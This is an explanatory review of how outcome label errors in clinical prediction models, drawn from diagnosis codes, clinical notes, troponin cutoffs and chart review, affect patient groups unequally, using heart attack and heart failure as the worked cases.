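# Outcome labels in clinical prediction models: how label errors affect patient groups unequally, with cardiovascular disease as the case

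## What a disease label is and where it can go wrong

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease now, or to develop it within a set time. Doctors use these models to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Older models combine a few measurements, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Newer ones use thousands of entries in a patient's electronic health record, or the raw trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

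Clinical prediction models learn from past patients. For each patient, the developer supplies the measurements and an outcome label, which is the recorded value, usually yes or no, that the model is to predict. Training then adjusts the model until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. Computer scientists call this supervised learning and often call the labels "ground truth", a term that *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) puts in quotation marks. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a heart failure model, which needs labelled patients with and without heart failure because it learns from the contrast between them. The model has no access to true disease status, meaning whether the patient in fact has or develops the disease. If a woman had the disease but her label is "no", the model is trained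 as if she were healthy, which lowers its estimates for patients who resemble her. Label noise is any disagreement between labels and true disease status, whether random or systematic.

Cardiovascular diseases, which affect the heart and blood vessels, are good examples because they leave such different kinds of evidence. In *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a consensus statement for four cardiology societies, Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) define a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, as the death of heart muscle cells because too little blood reaches them through the coronary arteries. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at abnormally high pressure. A stroke is damage to the brain from a blocked or burst blood vessel. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular, often fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers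 that makes strokes more likely. A heart attack or stroke happens on a particular date, whereas heart failure usually develops over months. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so that an ECG between episodes looks normal.

### From illness to label

A 72-year-old woman wakes one night with nausea, breathlessness and an ache between her shoulder blades. She is having a heart attack. She will be labelled as a case in a model's training data only if she seeks care, clinicians test her, a doctor makes the diagnosis and records it, a coder assigns it a code, and the developer's labelling rule covers that code.

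She may mistake the pain for indigestion and stay in bed. Mills and colleagues report that heart scans of people over 70 in the general population show signs of an unrecognised infarction in about one in five, though most of these infarctions are small. Some of those people felt nothing, while others ignored their symptoms or saw a doctor who missed the cause. If the woman dies at home, a doctor has to name a cause of death without an ECG or a blood test, and only a minority of people presumed to have died of a heart attack have an autopsy. The doctor may miss a heart attack or record one that did not happen, since other conditions also kill suddenly.

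If she reaches a hospital, the diagnosis depends on troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. Staff have to measure it more than once, because the definition requires a rise or fall as well as a value above a cutoff. If the triage nurse suspects a stomach complaint, nobody orders the test, and the record has no result. A developer who treats the missing result as "no heart attack" creates a label error. The cutoff can also cause errors. It is the 99th percentile among healthy people, and healthy women have less troponin than healthy men. For the newest troponin T test, the women's cutoff is half the men's. A laboratory that uses one cutoff for everybody will therefore report some women's abnormal results as normal. *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Zaman, Makarious and colleagues, 2026) points out that the previous international definition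 recommended separate cutoffs but did not require them. Older records may therefore mix the two practices.

A doctor reading test results can miss a heart attack or diagnose one that did not happen. Up to 90% of patients with acute heart failure have troponin T above the cutoff, according to Mills and colleagues, and many of them have had no infarction. The definition of the disease also changes. Under the previous definition, a "type 2" infarction occurred when another illness, such as severe anaemia or a racing heartbeat, deprived the heart of oxygen. Under the August 2026 definition, this is called secondary infarction and should be confirmed by imaging where feasible. One study suggests that this change will reduce the number of diagnoses in acutely ill patients. Two patients with the same illness, one treated in 2025 and the other in 2027, could therefore receive different labels even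 if neither doctor made a mistake.

A diagnosis code depends more on what the doctor writes than on the test results. In the United States, coders follow CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which covers the American version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A coder assigns a diagnosis code because the provider has stated that the condition exists, whether or not the record meets the clinical criteria. A written diagnosis of a heart attack is therefore coded even if there is little evidence for it. During a hospital stay, coders don't code an abnormal test result unless the provider notes that it is significant. Even a textbook rise and fall in troponin doesn't lead to a heart attack code if the provider hasn't written the diagnosis.

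*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders usually work after the patient has gone home, for reimbursement purposes, and without recording when the doctor made the diagnosis. The coding rules depend on the setting. If the woman's final note reads "probable myocardial infarction" and the hospital admitted her, the CDC rules require the coder to treat the infarction as established. If the emergency department sent her home, the same rules forbid that, and the coder records a symptom such as nausea instead. Coding can also miss most cases of a type of disease. Mills and colleagues report that in two European countries, fewer than 20% of patients who met the criteria for type 2 infarction received any infarction code. Chen and colleagues note that facilities also have financial incentives to under-report some outcomes and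 over-report others.

In the last step, the developer writes a label definition, which is the rule that turns a patient's record into an outcome label. (Medical informatics calls it a phenotype definition.) Under the CDC's coding rules, coders list the underlying illness ahead of a type 2 infarction, so a definition that requires a hospital stay with a heart attack as the principal diagnosis will miss most of those cases. The acute code also remains valid for four weeks after the event, so a developer who counts codes can count one heart attack twice. After four weeks, coders switch to an aftercare code or to one for "old myocardial infarction", which a careless definition will count as a new event, years late. If the woman went to a hospital with a separate record system, no definition will identify her. Cross and colleagues describe the same problem with heart failure codes used as model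 inputs, where software cannot distinguish a patient who never had the condition from one whose code is in another institution's records.

Modest losses at each step compound into a large one. In an invented example, if each of the six steps kept 90% of the true cases that reached it, the label would capture 53% of all true cases (0.9⁶). If two of those steps kept only 85% of women's cases, the figure for women would be 47%. Differences that no single clinic would notice can therefore produce a larger gap between groups.

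The stage at which a case is lost also affects whether it can be found later. Someone who reads the woman's full chart can catch a coder's mistake or a badly written rule, and sometimes a diagnosis the doctor missed. The chart is no help if she never went to hospital, and little help if nobody tested her. Only a study that examines people whether or not they sought care can find those cases.

### Where labels come from

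Diagnosis codes are the cheapest source because hospitals already produce them for billing, but their accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* covers 280 studies, and in the middle half of their results, codes captured between 44.0% and 91.4% of true cases. A developer can instead search clinical notes for phrases such as "myocardial infarction". Notes contain detail that codes leave out, but a crude search will also pick up "no sign of myocardial infarction" and "father died of myocardial infarction".

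Test results are more direct evidence of disease. Among the models reviewed in *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024), one took its labels for valve disease from specialists' readings of heart ultrasound scans. Another defined ischaemic heart disease as a narrowing of at least 50% in a coronary artery on an X-ray of the vessels, and a third used atrial fibrillation labels that ECG software had assigned automatically. These labels exist only for people who had the test. Prescriptions are indirect evidence. A blood thinner suggests atrial fibrillation, but doctors also prescribe it for clots in the leg, and untreated patients have no prescription to record. Death certificates include people who died outside hospital, but they involve the guesswork already described.

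Expert adjudication, in which specialists read the full record and apply fixed criteria, is the usual standard for judging the other sources. It is slow and expensive, and the habits of ordinary practice can influence experts' verdicts. Reviewers can also disagree. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, reviewers who judged the accuracy of codes at four Tasmanian hospitals agreed 69.3% of the time. Their task was looser than formal adjudication, but the result is a reason to treat any reference standard as a good approximation of true disease status.

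### Measuring the errors

Researchers measure a label's accuracy by comparing it with a better source and counting four kinds of patient. The table gives made-up figures for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a heart attack.

| | Had a heart attack | Had none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "yes" | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Label "no" | 28 | 882 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Label sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the label marks "yes" (72 out of 100, or 72%). Label specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the label marks "no" (882 out of 900, or 98%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients marked "yes" who have the disease (72 out of 90, or 80%).

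Reports on label accuracy often give only the PPV, because researchers can compute it from just the charts of the 90 patients marked "yes". The PPV leaves out the 28 missed cases, and it also depends on how common the disease is. If only 50 of 1,000 patients had a heart attack, a label with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly mark 36 of them and wrongly mark 19 people who had not had one, for a PPV of 65%. Prevalence differs by about this much between age groups. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) puts the prevalence of myocardial infarction at 9.5% in people over 60 and 3.8% in younger people. A lower PPV in one group therefore does not prove that coders or doctors treated its members' records less carefully.

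Kinds of label noise differ in what determines the chance of an error. With random noise, every true case has the same chance of a wrong label, as when a clerk occasionally mistypes a code. With group-dependent error, the rate differs between groups, so that the label misses, say, 40% of women's heart attacks and 25% of men's. With feature-dependent error, which machine learning papers call instance-dependent noise, the rate varies with patients' characteristics, even within one group. For example, heart attacks may go unrecorded more often in women without chest pain than in women with it. In symbols, if Y is true disease status and L is the label, the miss rate P(L = 0 | Y = 1) is a single number under random noise, one number per group under group-dependent error, and a function of the patient's characteristics under feature-dependent error. The kinds overlap in practice. If doctors overlook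 patients without chest pain, and one group has a larger share of such patients, the label will miss more of that group's disease even if doctors treat patients with the same symptoms identically.

AUROC and calibration measure the performance of the model itself. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Chen and colleagues warn that a model with a high AUROC can also miss many true cases.

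Developers normally compute both measures using labels from the same source as the training labels. One model in the review by Mihan and colleagues used ECGs to predict heart failure within five years, with outcomes taken from the health record. Its AUROC was 0.80 in younger patients and 0.66 in older ones. The gap could reflect worse predictions for older patients, worse labels for them, or both, and we can't tell which from the two AUROCs alone. Label errors can also make a model look better than it is, which is harder to notice. If a label misses a quarter of one group's heart attacks and the model learns to predict a quarter too few, its calibration in that group will look excellent when measured against that label.

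### The argument of Chen and colleagues

In a review first released as a preprint in 2020, Chen and colleagues examine how injustice can arise at each of five stages of a medical model, from choosing a problem to using the model in care. Their main example for outcome labels is cardiovascular disease. They write that a developer could define the outcome by whether specific phrases appear in clinical notes. But women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks) and can receive delayed care as a result. The notes may reflect this, so labels drawn from them may be skewed by gender.

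They draw two claims from this example. The first is that "differences in label noise results in disparities in model impact". Model impact means how a model's predictions change which patients are flagged, tested, treated or passed over. The second claim is that researchers are therefore responsible for choosing and improving disease labels so that existing inequalities do not grow worse.

The passage cites studies of women's symptoms and of delayed care, but none to support the claim that label noise affects models. Mihan and colleagues also infer that models will perform worse for women and ethnic minorities because doctors more often miss or delay their diagnoses. The claim about women's symptoms needs qualifying too. Mills and colleagues write that chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack in both sexes and is about as sensitive a sign in women as in men. The difference,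 they write, is that women more often have additional symptoms, which patients and clinicians are slower to connect with the heart.

The causal claim holds in a given case only if three conditions are met. First, the label must miss more of one group's disease than another's. Second, the model must reproduce this difference in its predictions, which depends on whether its inputs distinguish the patients whose disease goes unrecorded. Third, the lower risk estimate must change a decision about care. For example, a woman whose predicted risk drops from 30% to 25% would lose treatment at a clinic that treats patients above 27%, but would still be treated at a clinic with a 10% threshold.

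The claim about duty depends on the causal claim and on developers having better options. Chen and colleagues point to statistical corrections that use estimated error rates, labels that clinicians curate by hand, and clinical analysis of where errors arise. They also describe a common situation in which a "yes" label is reliable but a "no" may mean either a healthy patient or a missed case. Researchers can test the causal claim with chart reviews, screening studies, mathematical analysis, experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, and comparisons of models. Trials of methods for checking and repairing labels show what the duty requires in practice.

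## How accurate codes and clinical notes are when checked against medical charts

### Payment and coding

American hospitals and clinics record diagnosis codes mainly to get paid, so payment rules influence which diseases appear in a model's training data. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, compare the two main payment arrangements. Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays a hospital for each stay according to the patient's diagnosis group, which is based on the codes, and pays a doctor more for a visit recorded as complex. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount per member, and more for members whose recorded diagnoses indicate worse health.

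Both arrangements reward fuller recording. A coder who writes "acute systolic heart failure" instead of "heart failure" can earn a hospital thousands of dollars more, according to the journalist Elisabeth Rosenthal (reprinted in Naked Capitalism, 2017). Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated in *Upcoding* that Medicare Advantage members have diagnosis-based risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have under traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to providers. Hospitals and insurers blame each other for inflated coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a finding by Medicare's payment advisers that upcoding, or recording more illness than the patient's care supports, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans.

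The extra diagnoses behind higher risk scores may be correct. Dai and colleagues note that busy clinicians often leave long-standing conditions out of the record, so a financial reward may prompt them to record real disease. Correct additions raise a label's sensitivity and false ones lower its PPV, but the two cannot be told apart from a total. Whichever kind is more common, two patients with identical heart failure can have different chances of receiving a code because they have different insurance. If one ethnic or income group more often has the insurance that rewards coding, label errors will differ between groups.

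Insurers also push billing levels down. *United tells doctors if they're coding for more than their peers* (Chin, 2005) reported that UnitedHealth was warning primary care doctors that they billed for more high-intensity visits than their peers and could lose their contracts. Some doctors took this as encouragement to "downcode", or bill for less work than they had done. *Administrative AI* (2026), by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), reports that insurers now do some of the downcoding themselves, with software that lowers the level of a claim. These disputes are about how complex the visit was. A doctor can bill for a simpler visit and still record heart failure, so downcoding is weaker evidence of missing disease labels than its name suggests.

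### Codes compared with charts

Researchers check codes against the medical records behind them. Rye, Ofstad and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of diagnostic subgroups, patient- and hospital characteristics*, checked 8,639 cardiovascular diagnoses in 7,164 patients at two Norwegian hospitals. Five cardiologists divided up the records, which included notes, ECGs, blood tests and scans, and decided whether each diagnosis met international criteria. The diagnoses included transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief episode of stroke-like symptoms that leaves no new damage on a brain scan.

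| Coded diagnosis | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 95.8% | 90.5% |
| Heart failure | 75.1% | 93.0% |
| Heart failure, after a heart ultrasound scan | 97% | 94% |
| Stroke from a blocked vessel | 86.8% | 79.3% |
| Stroke from a burst vessel | 79.8% | 74.8% |
| TIA | 55.7% | 86.0% |

Codes were most accurate for diseases that doctors confirm with an objective test. Doctors can confirm a heart attack with a troponin test and an ECG, but they usually diagnose a TIA from the patient's account of symptoms that have already gone. A label covering both TIA and stroke would remove some of the errors. In 103 cases, for example, a patient with a TIA code had actually had a stroke.

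The heart failure figures depend heavily on whether doctors ordered an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. They ordered one for 62% of the patients with a heart failure code, and nearly all of those codes were right. By subtraction, only about 39% were right among the remaining patients. This gap is partly due to the study's method. The criteria require objective evidence of a heart problem, and the cardiologists marked a diagnosis "not valid" if the record lacked the information to confirm it, so a patient who had heart failure but no scan could count as a coding error. For the largest group of patients, the cardiologists could also answer "uncertain", and they did so 439 times, usually because they found no description of a scan. The 75% in the table excludes those cases. The PPV would be 78% if all of them were true cases and 67% if none were.

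PPV was also higher at the hospital that more often performed an echocardiogram before diagnosing heart failure. That hospital had done so before 60% of its diagnoses and had a PPV of 83%, compared with 42% and 61% at the other hospital. Codes would likewise appear less accurate for a group of patients who get fewer echocardiograms, even if just as many of them had heart failure.

Rye and colleagues also found that the PPV was lower in women than in men by 4 percentage points for heart attack, 6 for heart failure and 23 for TIA, with no clear difference for stroke. They suggest that women's different symptoms may have contributed. About 40% of the patients came from an all-women group with diagnoses going back to 1987, while all the men's diagnoses date from late 2006 or after. Tests were poorer in 1987, which could explain some of the gap. A lower PPV means that a larger share of the women's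 "yes" labels were false. Chen and colleagues worry about women whose disease has no label, but Rye and colleagues did not test for this because they do not give sensitivity by sex.

Accuracy also varied with a code's position in the record and where the patient was treated. Coders list the main diagnosis first. Heart failure, stroke and TIA codes listed later had a PPV at least 15 percentage points lower than those listed first, and 63% of the heart failure codes were listed later. Heart failure codes from cardiology wards were right 90% of the time, compared with 46% for those from surgical, orthopaedic and maternity wards. Codes from outpatient visits were less reliable than those from hospital stays, perhaps because outpatients have fewer tests, or because doctors at follow-up visits reuse the code for an illness that is over.

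A developer might respond by accepting only codes listed first. Soltani, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of heart failure hospitalization from NHS Digital data*, show that this can miss true cases. English hospitals can list up to 20 diagnoses per admission. The researchers wanted to know which patients who had had a heart MRI scan in Manchester were later admitted to hospital because of heart failure. Reviewers who could not see the codes read the records of 252 patients with a heart failure code or a related one, and of 252 patients of similar age and sex without one. They found ten true cases, all among the coded patients. Only 23 patients had a code from the ICD's heart failure category (I50) listed first, and four of them were true cases, giving a sensitivity of 40% and a PPV of 17%. Accepting the same codes in any position caught all ten cases but flagged 220 patients,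 so the PPV fell to 5%. With only ten cases these figures are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the 40% sensitivity runs from 12% to 74%.

Of 33 false positives with a heart failure code listed first, 26 were patients who had come in for a planned procedure, usually to have a device such as a pacemaker fitted or adjusted. Many of them may well have had heart failure, in which case the code was right about the disease but wrong as a label for a hospital stay caused by it. England's national heart failure audit excludes planned procedures, and applying its rule doubled the PPV to 36%. A PPV measured for one outcome may therefore not apply when a developer uses the same code to define another.

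### Cases that codes miss

Reviews find that codes miss a much larger share of heart failure cases than of heart attacks. *Validity of Acute Cardiovascular Outcome Diagnoses Recorded in European Electronic Health Records* (Davidson, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) covers 81 studies from 11 countries. Codes captured at least 80% of heart attacks in ten of the 11 studies that measured sensitivity for them. For heart failure, codes captured 66% of cases or fewer in eight of nine studies, and the lowest figure was 11%. The PPV for heart failure was at least 80% in 14 of 19 studies, so a heart failure code in a European record is usually right, but the absence of a code is much weaker evidence that a patient does not have heart failure.

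McCormick, Lacaille and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Validity of Heart Failure Diagnoses in Administrative Databases*, using older and mostly North American studies. Their pooled specificity was 97%, but their pooled sensitivity was 75%, so codes missed about a quarter of cases. They note that people with heart failure are often hospitalized for another heart or lung condition, and the discharge record may then leave out the heart failure.

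The Norwegian sensitivity of 93% is much higher, probably because Rye and colleagues had less chance of finding missed cases. They checked patients with related codes, such as those for heart muscle disease, and noted unlisted diagnoses in some of the charts they were already reading. They did not search the charts of patients without any cardiovascular code, and they warn that they may therefore have overestimated sensitivity.

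One large English comparison reports missed cases by sex. Persson, Sponholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Quality and Completeness of Myocardial Infarction Recording in Clinical Practice Research Datalink*, linked the general practice and hospital records of about 49,000 patients. Hospitals send general practitioners (GPs) a report on each stay, so a heart attack should appear in both records. The hospital record or other strong evidence supported 94% of the heart attacks in GP records. But GP records included only 78% of the 1,125 well-supported heart attacks in hospital records.

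The share was 74% for women and 80% for men, and it fell from 88% in patients under 60 to 70% in those aged 80 or over. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the sex gap of 1 to 11 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It may instead reflect age, because women tend to have heart attacks later in life than men and the figures are not adjusted for age. Whatever the cause, a model trained on GP records will have labels that omit a larger share of women's heart attacks than men's. Leaving out patients who died or whose records ended within 30 days raised the overall share to about 85%. This suggests that practices often fail to record fatal heart attacks, in which case labels from these records would miss some of the most serious cases.

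This study compared one set of codes with another, so it could not count heart attacks missing from both. The share of GP-recorded heart attacks that matched the hospital record in both diagnosis and date rose from 69% in 2000–2004 to 78% in 2005–2009 and 92% after 2014. In 2004 and 2005, England began tying hospital payments to coded activity and rewarding GPs for data quality. These incentives may have contributed to the rise, but it had started earlier, so they explain at most part of it.

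### Labels from clinical notes

The simplest way to turn clinical notes into labels is a keyword rule, such as marking "yes" whenever a note contains "heart failure" or "CHF" (congestive heart failure). Such a rule also marks "yes" when the note says that the patient doesn't have heart failure, that a relative has it, or that the doctor plans to "rule out heart failure". Programmers can add exceptions for "no", "father" or "rule out" near the keyword, but doctors word things in too many ways for a list to cover. Doctors also copy text from earlier notes, so a suspected diagnosis can stay in the record for years after a scan has ruled it out.

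A trained classifier learns the exceptions from examples. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, built one from 2,800 notes on 1,821 patients at two Boston hospitals. Five annotators each read a share of the notes and recorded whether the writer affirmed that the patient had, or had once had, heart failure. The best classifier was a logistic regression, which counts words and phrases in the note and gives each a weight. "CHF" had a weight of +2.39, "CHF father" −1.15 and "no CHF" −0.72. A note about a father's heart failure contains "CHF" as well as "CHF father", so the negative weight may cancel only part of the positive one. Causes of false positives included family history, unusual denials (such as a doctor's remark that the picture did not seem consistent with heart failure) and standard instructions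 telling patients to mention CHF to their doctor before surgery.

On the same patients, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.964 with notes alone, 0.646 with codes alone and 0.968 with notes, codes and medications together. The test favoured the notes because annotators took the true label from the same note that the classifier read. If a patient with heart failure came in with a sprained wrist and the doctor didn't mention her heart, her true label for that note was "no", and her correct heart failure code counted against the codes. At one hospital, annotators found an affirmed diagnosis in just under half of the notes from patients with a heart failure code, and some of the remaining patients may have had the disease. An independent standard, such as cardiologists reading the whole chart with the scans, could have produced a smaller gap between notes and codes.

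Sumsion and colleagues also estimate that the classifier would misclassify only 1.6% of patients in the general hospital population, but they weighted the error rates incorrectly. They multiplied the error rate in each of four patient groups by a number meant to represent the group's prevalence, and the four numbers add up to about 21% instead of 100%. Weighting the same error rates by each group's share of their random sample of 1,000 patients gives 8.5%. The true rate could be lower, because the researchers tested the classifier on notes they had picked for heart-related words, and notes without such words are probably easier to classify. They report accuracy by hospital but not by sex or ethnic group, and only 69 of the 1,821 patients were Black.

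Reading thousands of notes by hand is expensive, so some developers instead train a classifier to predict patients' codes from their notes. Sumsion and colleagues criticise an earlier heart failure study for judging its model against codes. If codes miss a quarter of heart failure cases, as in the pooled estimate from McCormick and colleagues, a classifier that reproduced the codes perfectly would miss the same quarter and still score an AUROC of 1 against them. If a woman's notes clearly described heart failure but she had no code for it, her record would train the classifier to predict no heart failure from such descriptions.

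Large language models need fewer hand-made rules because they interpret a phrase in its context. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* describes one that extracts 31 heart conditions from MRI reports, along with their severity and the radiologist's degree of certainty. In the three reports where the model was marked wrong most often on severity and certainty, many of the errors were the human annotators'. Some of the wording was ambiguous. For example, "no significant atrial enlargement" could mean that the atria were normal or slightly enlarged. When software is this accurate, mistakes in the reference labels limit how well a test can measure its accuracy.

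Language models can also do some of the work of adjudicators in clinical trials. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, a specialised model called Fu-LLM was given 1,046 accounts of follow-up calls to patients in a Chinese heart trial. It classified whether they had died, gone into hospital or taken their medicines more accurately than human adjudicators and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. Newer versions have since replaced those general models, so the comparison is weak evidence of the current gap. The questions were also fairly simple, since it is easier to establish that a patient went into hospital than that heart failure was the reason.

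*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested 11 language models on 30 invented patients. All of them identified risk factors such as smoking almost perfectly, but they were less accurate when they assigned a final risk category. The best model's agreement with a panel of cardiologists was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ten of the 11 underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. Assigning an outcome label can likewise require both extraction and judgement, such as finding a raised troponin and an ambiguous ECG in the notes and then judging whether they amount to a heart attack. Models are also limited to what the doctor wrote. If the note attributes a woman's breathlessness to anxiety and records no heart tests, a model that reads it perfectly will still label her as not having heart failure,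 even if she has it.

### AI scribes

Ambient AI scribes now draft many doctors' notes by listening to the consultation. PHTI cites a survey in which every large American health system that responded had adopted AI for documentation. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports that the notes get longer. They may also contain more diagnoses. Dai and colleagues cite a cancer practice in Texas where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1, and a Virginia health system where diagnoses that affect Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14% per visit. The company that sells the scribe published the Virginia figure. In a UCSF study of 1,565 doctors, those who adopted scribes billed for 5.8% more work than those who did not, and insurers did not reject more of their claims.

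More recorded diagnoses could make labels more or less accurate. An AI scribe corrects a label error when it records heart failure that a hurried doctor would have left out, but it can also introduce errors. In the randomized trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 outpatient doctors either used one of two scribes or worked as usual. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Clinicians whose comments appear in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* also had a financial motive for using scribes, which they valued partly for capturing the wording that payment rules require.

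A rise in coding can be hard to interpret, as an example from maternity care shows. HealthLeaders reports insurers' figures for hospitals with fast-growing coding, where the share of maternity stays coded for anaemia after birth rose from 4.0% in 2022 to 12.3% in 2025, while blood transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. The insurers see a mismatch between bills and care. But mild anaemia doesn't require a transfusion, so the extra codes could also be real cases that hospitals used to ignore. The figures also don't isolate the effect of AI. To find out whether added heart disease diagnoses are real, researchers would have to compare diagnoses written with and without an AI scribe against an independent examination of the same patients.

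Until someone does, developers whose data span the arrival of scribes should not assume that a rise in recorded heart failure is a rise in disease. The change may also be uneven, since the providers without these tools tend to be smaller, rural and independent, according to PHTI. If scribes lead to fuller records, a rural patient will be less likely to have a heart failure label than an equally ill patient at a large city hospital.

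### The limits of chart review

Scribes also complicate chart review. A reviewer relies on the notes, so if a scribe added a diagnosis that the doctor never made, and the doctor didn't delete it, the reviewer may confirm the resulting code. Reference standards were uncertain even before scribes. Davidson and colleagues judged the reference standard to be at low risk of bias in only 36 of their 81 studies. Many of the studies described it poorly, and in some it was not independent of the record being tested. Measured accuracy also depends on the diagnostic criteria. In one study in their review, the PPV of heart attack codes was 53% under an older set of criteria from the World Health Organization and 86% under a newer set from cardiology societies.

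Sensitivity estimates are especially uncertain. Many patients lack the code and few of them have the disease, so most studies read few of their charts or none. Soltani and colleagues read more than most, checking 252 of the roughly 1,200 uncoded patients in their study, and found no missed cases. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or about 14 missed cases among the 1,200. Since they found only ten cases in total, the sensitivity of codes in any position could be below 50% instead of the 100% they measured.

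Even a review of every chart would miss disease that nobody investigated. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men have heart failure, and that doctors investigate and diagnose 60 of the women and 80 of the men. Coders then record 90% of the diagnoses in each sex, so 54 women and 72 men receive a code. Reviewers who read all 200 charts would find only the diagnosed patients, and would report that the codes have 90% sensitivity in both sexes. Among all patients who have heart failure, the sensitivity is actually 54% for women and 72% for men.

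## Which patients' heart disease goes unrecorded

Researchers can find the patients that chart reviews miss by giving every patient the same blood test, taking an ECG from each member of a population sample, or fitting people with heart monitors, and comparing the results with what doctors had already found.

These studies can also help explain why one group has less recorded disease than another. If false positives are rare, a group's recorded rate is roughly its true rate multiplied by the label's sensitivity in that group. Suppose one group's recorded rate is 58% of another's. Three explanations fit the records alone equally well. The disease could be equally common in both groups, with the label missing far more cases in the first. It could also be 42% less common in the first group, if the label is equally sensitive in both. Or the first group's true rate and label sensitivity could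 each be about 76% of the second group's (0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58).

### Symptoms and delay in women's heart attacks

Chen and colleagues' example depends on women's symptoms differing from men's, and Canto and colleagues asked in 2007 whether that difference was real. Later studies have found at most a modest difference in chest pain. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 consecutive patients whom doctors at an Edinburgh hospital suspected of having acute coronary syndrome. Among those who did have it, 82% of women and 86% of men had chest pain, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions* (Hummel, van Oortmerssen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study in which about 93% of both women and men with a heart attack reported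 chest pain.

The gap was larger in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019), which analysed a trial at ten Scottish hospitals. Among patients with raised troponin, 66% of women and 74% of men came in with chest pain. With symptoms known for about 9,200 patients, this gap is very unlikely to be chance, although Lee and colleagues describe the sexes as equally likely to have chest pain. But it may not reflect a difference between women's and men's heart attacks, because something other than a lack of blood supply had injured the heart in 38% of the women and 24% of the men.

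ECGs differed more clearly between women and men. In Edinburgh, 19% of women with acute coronary syndrome had ST elevation, the classic ECG sign of a major heart attack, compared with 31% of men. A woman may therefore be harder to diagnose than a man with the same chest pain.

Neither Scottish study can show how often doctors overlook a woman's heart problem because her symptoms are unusual, since both included only patients whom a doctor already suspected of having one. A woman whose nausea led the triage nurse to suspect a stomach complaint would not have been in either study. If doctors suspect heart attacks mainly in people with chest pain, the women and men they suspect will have similar symptoms, even if heart attack symptoms generally differ between the sexes.

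Delayed care, which Bugiardini and colleagues studied in 2017, affects labels less directly. Shah, Ferry and Mills (2017), in *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women*, list the time people take to seek help among the possible reasons why women are more likely to die after a heart attack. But a woman who reaches hospital six hours late still has a correct "yes" label if her doctors then make the diagnosis. Delay causes a label error only if she dies or recovers before anybody makes the diagnosis. Longer delays in women are evidence of worse care, but only indirect evidence of missing labels.

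### Troponin cutoffs for women and men

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the blood test itself was missing women's heart attacks. The laboratory measured every patient's troponin with two tests. Doctors saw only the results of the ordinary test, which had one cutoff for everybody. The other, a high-sensitivity test, can measure the very small amounts of troponin in healthy people's blood. Two cardiologists diagnosed each patient from their records and the ordinary test's result. They then reclassified the patients using the high-sensitivity test, first with a shared cutoff and then with separate cutoffs for women and men.

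| Test and cutoff (nanograms per litre) | Women with a heart attack | Men with a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, 50 for everybody | 55 (11%) | 117 (19%) |
| High-sensitivity test, 26 for everybody | 80 (16%) | 142 (23%) |
| High-sensitivity test, 16 for women and 34 for men | 111 (22%) | 131 (21%) |

The number of women with a diagnosis doubled, only partly because of the separate cutoffs. The better test with its lower shared cutoff accounted for 25 of the 56 additional women, and lowering the women's cutoff further accounted for the other 31. The hospital's original cutoff for the ordinary test was also high, at 50 rather than the manufacturer's 99th percentile of 28, because its laboratory could not measure lower values precisely enough.

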